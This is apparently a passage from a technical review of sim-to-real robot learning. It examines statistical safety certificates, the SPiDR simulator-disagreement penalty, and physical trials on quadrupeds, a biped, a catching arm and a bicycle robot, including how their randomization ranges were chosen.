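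The basic result assumes that the simulator reproduces the real robot's random behaviour exactly. Vincent and colleagues then relax this assumption with an allowance α. For failures, α limits how far the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one. For a general cost, such as energy used or distance from the goal, α limits how far the simulated probability that the cost stays below any given level may exceed the real one.

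Even a small α matters. Suppose an engineer wants a cost limit that 70% of runs will stay within, with at least 80% confidence. From 100 simulated runs, the method takes the 75th lowest cost, which gives 84% confidence. If the real costs are worse by an α of 0.05, the confidence in that limit can drop to 45%. Taking the 80th lowest cost instead brings it back above 80%. The failure limit rises by α, from 1% to 6%.

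α is hard to find. Vincent and colleagues suggest estimating it from past experience or by comparing simulated and real runs. But for failures, measuring α requires measuring how often the real robot fails, which is what the certificate was supposed to provide. The overlap argument behind the simulation lemma gives another way to bound α. If the total variation distance is at most δ at every step, α is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ over T steps. To keep α at 0.05 over 200 steps, δ must be below 0.00026, and few simulators will match a real robot that closely.

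Vincent and colleagues ran all their experiments in the MuJoCo simulator. They imitated a reality gap by changing how widely the robot's starting position varied, without changing the dynamics. The bounds with an allowance held whenever the shift was within α. These experiments confirm the mathematics but don't measure how large α is for a real robot.

They also correct for choosing among controllers. If an engineer tests ten equally good controllers and keeps the one with the best 95% bound, luck influences the choice, and confidence in that bound can fall to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. For a failure limit of 1%, restoring 95% confidence requires 525 successful runs per controller instead of 299. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten controllers without this correction, but they also tested their final controllers in 20,000 further simulated scenarios, which should resolve the problem for the simulation.

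The runs can also be done on the physical robot, in which case no α is needed. The number of runs then restricts how good the limit can be, as with the 40 successes on the Robotarium.

### A new controller reaches new states

Every guarantee in this section holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Suppose the real arm joint from the earlier examples has the highest gain, lowest friction and lightest payload within its limits. An engineer records its forward motion under torques of up to 1 N·m, and the largest error approaches 0.047 rad/s per step. A new controller then applies 2 N·m, where the error is 0.09 rad/s per step. A bound fitted to the recordings fails at every such step, however many transitions the engineer recorded.

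If the new controller uses each combination of state and command at most κ times as often as the sampling did, at most a fraction κε of its steps exceed the bound. On the Robotarium, Akella and colleagues sampled commands evenly over the whole range. For a controller that stays within a tenth of that range, κ is at least 10, so at ε = 0.005 the share of steps outside the bound could be 5% instead of 0.5%. The samples don't limit κ for hidden quantities, such as the phase of a quadruped's gait, which may differ between sampling and normal walking.

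A bound that is likely to hold at each step can still fail over a long run. With 99.5% coverage per step and independent errors, all 200 steps of a run stay within the bound only 37% of the time. With the quadruped's 97% coverage, the figure is 0.2%. Guaranteeing a 99% chance that a whole run stays within the bound, regardless of how the errors depend on each other, requires an ε of 0.00005, which takes about 60,000 samples. Even if every step stays within the bound, the errors can add up. If the gap of 0.198 is a distance in metres, ten steps allow a deviation of almost 2 m, the full width of the arena.

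Sampling whole runs avoids the second problem but worsens the first. A run depends on the controller at every step, so a certificate from physical runs covers only the controller that produced them. Lützow and colleagues take half-second windows from the motions in the data set, and they state that the guarantee doesn't hold under changed operating conditions.

After fitting their models of the Schunk arm, Liu and colleagues had a computer choose feedback gains that would keep the tracking error as small as possible for all disturbances in the fitted sets. They had recorded the data with a controller whose natural frequency, a measure of how fast it corrects errors, was 20 rad/s. For the first joint, the continuous-time model without delay or observer led to a frequency of 100 rad/s, which makes the pull towards the target 25 times as strong as during the recordings. The real robot became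 unstable with gains designed from models that left out the delay.

The delay alone can explain this. At those gains, the feedback loop tolerates up to 74 degrees of phase lag in its critical range, around 190 rad/s, where an 8 ms delay causes 86 degrees. The feedback was much slower during the recordings, so the same delay looked like a modest disturbance. When the model included both the delay and the observer, the computed value was 19 rad/s, close to the recorded one, and the robot stayed stable.

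Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to two causes. Reachset conformance transfers limits on where the robot can go but not stability, and the test motions had not excited the missing dynamics strongly enough. To fix this, they design a controller, run it on the robot, add the new recordings, and refit the model, repeating these steps until the new data already lie inside the reachable sets. The full model passed on the first attempt for all six joints, while the model with delay but no observer needed a second round for two of them.

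Each round of this cycle runs an untested controller on the physical arm, and Liu and colleagues warn that testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator. Raising the gains in small steps would reduce this danger by keeping the robot close to states it has already visited.

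## Trials of simulator-trained policies on physical robots

A policy trained in simulation still has to run on the robot, however good its guarantee. A physical trial can show whether allowing for the reality gap in training helps. But trials take time and can break the robot, and most studies report only a few.

### A penalty for disagreement among simulators

*SPiDR* builds on the Wasserstein cost bound described earlier, under which a policy's real cost is at most its simulated cost plus a multiple of the simulator's average error. A policy would therefore stay within its budget on the robot if training replaced the cost c(s, a) of each step with

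c(s, a) + γL / (1 − γ) × max over ξ in Ξ of W( P_ξ, P_real )

Nobody can calculate the added term in advance, because both L and P_real depend on the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with λv(s, a), where v measures how much the predictions of randomized simulators differ and λ is a constant weight.

As in ordinary domain randomization, the policy acts in many simulators with different parameters. At every step, n further simulators with random parameters start from the same state, apply the same action and predict the next state. The algorithm adds up the variances of these predictions over all components j of the state:

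v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var( s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ )

It then adds λv to the recorded cost, discards the n predictions and continues the run in the original simulator. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that handles a cost limit can train on the result. The penalty steers the policy away from states where the simulators disagree. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and the motor pushed hard.

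### When the disagreement bounds the real error

The paper's theorem on the variance needs three assumptions. The real transition distribution, and that of every simulator, must lie within a Kullback-Leibler distance ε of the mixture, which is the average distribution over all the simulators. No two states can be further apart than some distance d_s. And the n predictions must always spread out, with an average distance from their mean of at least c₃. Then, with high probability,

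max over ξ of W( P_ξ, P_real ) ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between a simulated outcome and a real one by the sum of their distances to the mean of the predictions. Because the simulator and the robot are both close to the mixture, the proof can use the mixture's average distance to that mean for both, which loosens the bound by an amount that depends on ε. It then replaces the mixture with the n samples, which adds the terms that shrink as n grows.

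The result so far is a distance, while v is a squared distance. The proof converts one into the other by dividing by c₃, so C₁ is 2/c₃. The arm joint from earlier sections shows why this step needs a minimum spread. With the joint's slowest, nominal and fastest versions as the ensemble, halving the torque from 2 to 1 N·m reduces the nominal model's largest error by about half, from 0.09 to 0.047 rad/s, but reduces the variance to a quarter, from 0.0032 to 0.0008. The smallest sufficient λ is therefore about twice as large at 1 N·m as at 2 N·m.

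The algorithm uses only the first term of the theorem. This can be enough because the third assumption keeps v above c₃², so a large enough λ also covers the other terms. But the theorem doesn't help an engineer find that λ. The theorem's constants grow with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot unless the engineer divides the state space into cells. With eight simulators and 95% confidence, the third term alone is at least 2.5 times d_s, although no two distributions can be more than d_s apart. For a joint divided into 10,000 states, the term falls below d_s only with about 370,000 simulators.

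### The race car and the quadruped

The physical tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena, and harder collisions brought larger penalties. The Go1 had to follow commands for speed and turning, with a penalty of 1 whenever any joint came too close to the end of its range. The experimenters ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, with the same command sequences for every policy.

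Plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within the limit on both. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the robot. The Go1 result also held when PPO replaced SAC as the learning algorithm.

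RAMU, a robust method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, followed the commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. This comparison is weak evidence about worst-case training because RAMU trained only on the nominal simulator, without randomization. The paper suggests that this caused the falls and that RAMU might transfer better with randomization.

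The comparison with plain randomization is fairer, but it concerns joint limits, not falls. The experimenters also tried a simpler remedy on the car, training with a lower cost budget. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not to the required level, even with a training budget of zero. One reason is that the learning algorithm failed to meet that budget in simulation. A lower budget also penalizes every state equally, while SPiDR's penalty depends on the state and action.

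### How little ten successes prove

If a policy completes ten trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26% at 95% confidence, by the sample-size formula from the previous section. The bound is 45% for five failure-free trials and 63% for three.

SPiDR's record on the Go1 may be somewhat better than that. Ten trials can't produce RAMU's 12%, so the figure must combine several policies. It would match six successes in 50 trials, with ten trials for each of five policies. If SPiDR also completed 50 trials, its average failure rate over the five policies is below 5.8% at the same confidence level, but the limit for any one policy is still 26%. These limits apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and the Go1 trials repeated the same commands. The average cost has a similar weakness, because ten trials can easily miss a rare, high-cost collision.

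### Simulated tests and the number of simulators

SPiDR's simulated tests cover a wider range of errors. In five of the six tasks, the test changed parameters that training had kept fixed, such as the length of a walker's torso. In the sixth, a simulated version of the race car, the policy was trained on a simple model without tyre forces and tested on one with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. No parameter values in the training model can reproduce those effects, so this test includes residual mismatch, unlike the friction and mass experiments described earlier.

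SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, and plain domain randomization met it in none. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from a standard benchmark, but only SPiDR was safe on the simulated car. Widening the randomized throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make plain domain randomization safe on the car, which is what one would expect if the main error was in the equations.

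The experimenters also varied the ensemble size n from 1 to 128 on three walking and running tasks. With eight or more simulators, the cost stayed within the budget on all three tasks, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer. With n = 1, the variance across simulators is zero, so there is no penalty and the method amounts to plain randomization. Under the proof's definition of variance, the average penalty is half its full value for n = 2 and seven eighths for n = 8. Part of the benefit of a larger ensemble may therefore come from a larger penalty, which raising λ would also produce.

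### A bound or a tuned penalty

In the earlier three-state example from the same paper, every simulator moves the robot to state 1 or state 2 with nearly equal probability, so the variance v is about 0.25 whatever the simulator's error ε is. At γ = 0.99 the necessary safety margin is 99ε, so the right λ is about 396ε. The engineer can't learn ε from the simulators and has to choose λ using knowledge of the real robot.

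Under SPiDR's practical instructions, the engineer first records the typical size of v in simulation and chooses values of λ that make the penalty about as large as the cost. The engineer then tests policies on the physical robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. On the race car, the values tested were 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough.

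In these experiments, λv was a tuned proxy for the bound. Starting with a large λ is safer than tuning without a penalty, because the first policy run on the robot is overcautious. The paper argues that even this first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, but how large that is depends on the engineer's judgement of the simulator.

The closest thing to a direct check was in simulation. On all six tasks, the average penalty was larger than the difference in cost between the training and test systems, though only barely for a walking humanoid. This supports using the penalty as an allowance for the total cost of a run, but it doesn't show that λv bounds the Wasserstein distance at each step. The hardware trials didn't measure that distance.

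### Joint friction and delay on the Bolt biped

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, give an opinion on which parameters matter most on a real robot, which SPiDR's experiments don't show. They worked with Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet and no arms, and randomized the ground and the robot's mass, inertia, joint friction, actuator delay and sensor noise. They found joint friction and delay indispensable, and report that without an accurate model of joint friction, the robot collapsed as soon as they deployed the policy.

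The study doesn't give a number of trials for this finding or show results with either effect removed. The finding also concerns including friction in the model rather than randomizing it. PACE, described earlier, transferred walking policies trained in simulation with fitted joint friction and delay, without randomizing the joint dynamics. The two studies agree if the simulator needs roughly the right friction and delay, and randomization is one way to allow for uncertainty in their values.

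Roux and colleagues tested the final policy more thoroughly. They commanded speeds from −1 to 1 m/s in steps of 0.1, forwards and sideways, with at least three runs each. The robot moved in the right direction but drifted considerably, especially at higher speeds. They attribute the drift to the lack of a speed measurement. They also pushed the robot more than 300 times with an instrumented stick, increasing the force until it fell, and recorded the largest impulse it withstood from each direction.

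That number can be optimistic, because a robot that survives a push once may fall the next time. The example impulse, 4% of the robot's weight for one second, changes its speed by about 0.4 m/s, which is within the range of the random pushes in training (up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis). The robot also kept its balance when someone pulled away the carpet it was walking on.

### Catching a ball on a flat plate

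*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison among these studies. It trained a robot arm to catch a ball on a flat plate 24 cm wide, from which the ball easily bounces or rolls off. Ordinary domain randomization simulates one ball at a time, but this method simulates up to 200 balls with different sizes, friction and bounciness, all flying towards the same plate at once without touching each other. The policy receives a summary of all their positions and speeds and must choose one motion that works well on average. On the real robot, the summary describes a single ball.

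They support the method with a theorem that bounds the real cost, defined as minus the return. With N balls in the set, and with high probability,

real cost ≤ average cost over the N balls + G(N) + D

G(N) shrinks as N grows. D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the ball's parameters, defined as the largest difference in average cost that any policy has between the two. Ren and colleagues call D irreducible because simulating more balls doesn't reduce it. The theorem provides no way to calculate D. The simulator's equations are used for both distributions, so D doesn't include residual mismatch.

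The theorem also doesn't establish an advantage over ordinary randomization. Ren and colleagues treat ordinary randomization as the case N = 1, but it draws a new ball for each run and so trains on many thousands of them. The proof also assumes that changing one ball affects only that ball's cost. In training, the policy reacts to the whole set, so changing one ball changes the plate's motion and therefore every other ball's cost.

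The physical results are much stronger than the theorem. Each policy had 60 trials, in which four kinds of ball rolled off a ramp five times at each of three speeds. The new policy caught 41 balls, a policy trained on one ball at a time caught 8, and a hand-written rule that followed the ball caught 3. The 95% confidence intervals for the two trained policies' catch rates are about 56 to 79% and 7 to 24%, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

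The cause of the gain is less certain. Ren and colleagues say the single-ball policy was very sensitive to noise in the ball's measured position, which led to jerky motions that knocked the ball away. The new method may therefore have helped more with sensing errors than with errors in friction or bounce. Some of the gain could also come from extra data. In simulation with noisy measurements, giving the single-ball policy 50 times as many simulations raised its success rate from 55 to 73%, while the new method reached 89% with the same number of balls. The physical trials did not include the single-ball policy trained on the extra simulations.

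Ren and colleagues also point out that training can fail if the balls end up in very different places, because they all share one motion. Catching removes energy and keeps the balls together, but throwing would drive them apart.

### A learned model of the Go1's motors

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, replaced the simulator's motor model for a Go1 with an actuator network trained on joint data recorded while a policy ran on the robot. They also randomized foot friction and mass, and added random pushes. They report significant difficulties with transfer before adding the network but, like Roux and colleagues, give no counts.

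Under the simulator-trained policy, the robot stumbled but didn't fall when kicked three times, harder each time. Three successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. In a 35-second test with smoothly varying commands, the policy followed them about as well as the robot's built-in controller did. However, the built-in controller was given slower commands because it made the robot's feet slip at the original speeds.

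The policy trained at 50 actions per second but ran on the robot at 100, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz say looked more stable. On the robot, each action lasted half as long as in training, so the transition distributions would have differed even if the simulator had been perfect. A bound calculated for the training time step would not have applied to these trials.

### Deliberate changes of friction, slope and payload

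A trial is more informative when the experimenter changes one physical condition and compares policies that differ in one part of their training. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, came close to this with a Go2 on a wet vinyl sheet. Both policies trained with random masses, limb lengths and centres of mass, but one trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 and the other with values between 0.6 and 1.0. The team alternated trials of the two policies so that gradual changes in the wet surface would not favour either one.

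On vinyl, the robot fell in three of ten trials with fixed-friction training and in none of ten with random friction. This difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. If the robot were equally likely to fall under either policy, three falls in 20 trials would all occur under the fixed-friction policy about 11% of the time. A fourth fall under that policy would have lowered the figure to 4%. On carpet, the two policies performed almost identically.

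The effect was clearer on an incline in an indoor facility that imitates the lunar surface. A policy trained without randomization fell in nine of ten trials, although it had walked well on flat ground there. The random-friction policy, which had also trained only on flat ground, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed the incline or stopped partway. Counting only falls would overrate this policy, because it didn't complete the task when it stopped.

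*CARO* (2026) describes trials on a physical Lite3 quadruped with added weight and a shifted centre of mass. All the methods in the study were trained with the same randomization ranges, so the comparisons test the design of the policies rather than the width of the ranges.

A long run is another way to collect evidence. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a bicycle robot on 1,000 randomly generated pieces of mountain trail. The robot then raced across all sections of a real kilometre-long trail at an average of 3.26 m/s. At 50 actions per second, that distance takes about 15,000 actions. These actions are not independent trials, because they share one robot and one trail.

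### Where the randomization ranges come from

The table compares the ranges in these studies. A multiplication sign marks a factor applied to the nominal value.

| Robot | Contact friction | Mass | Other randomized dynamics | Taken from the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car (SPiDR) | not listed | not listed | throttle 0.4 to 0.6 | penalty weight λ |
| Bolt | 0.4 to 1.5 | × 0.8 to 1.2 | joint friction 0.01 to 0.1, inertia × 0.8 to 1.2, centre of mass ± 2 cm, delay of 0 to 2 simulation steps | none reported |
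| Catching arm | 0 to 0.1 | not listed | ball radius 2 to 4 cm, bounciness (restitution) 0.4 to 0.7 | arm's controller gains |
| Go1 with learned motor model | 0.4 to 1.1 | × 0.8 to 1.3 | centre of mass ± 0.025 | motor model |
| Go2 on wet vinyl | 0.6 to 1.0 | around default values | limb lengths and centre of mass, around default values | none reported |

None of these studies reports basing a range on a measurement, so the experimenters apparently chose every range by hand. They used their measurements for single values, such as the catching arm's gains, or for the motor model. The coverage assumption is therefore untested in every row. It may well be false for the wet vinyl, which Naik and colleagues chose to imitate ice, because its friction coefficient is probably below 0.6. The policy trained with random friction still stayed upright, so coverage isn't always necessary for success.

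A hand-chosen range can be too wide for one quantity and too narrow for another. The range chosen for Bolt varies both mass and inertia by 20%. The same range would have covered the error in the drawn mass of Tytan's thigh, described earlier, but not the error in its drawn inertia.

Some simulator values depend on what the learning algorithm can handle. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) varies the masses of objects around measured values but fixes the friction of the robot gripper's pads at 2. An earlier set-up used 100, which let the simulated gripper hold objects in physically impossible ways. Policies trained from scratch with low friction failed to learn, so the experimenters looked for the lowest value that still allowed training, which means the value reflects the difficulty of training more than the properties of the pads' rubber.

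Experimenters also choose ranges by comparing their results. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow set, 0.27 m/s with the wide set and 0.20 m/s with the set the study adopted. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. According to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, heavy randomization can do worse than mild randomization because it makes policies overcautious and slows training.

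A range chosen for good performance is a training setting and does not bound the real robot's parameters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, then randomizing the remaining uncertainty. The catching study identified its arm's dynamics in this way but did not measure how much the friction and bounce of its four balls varied.
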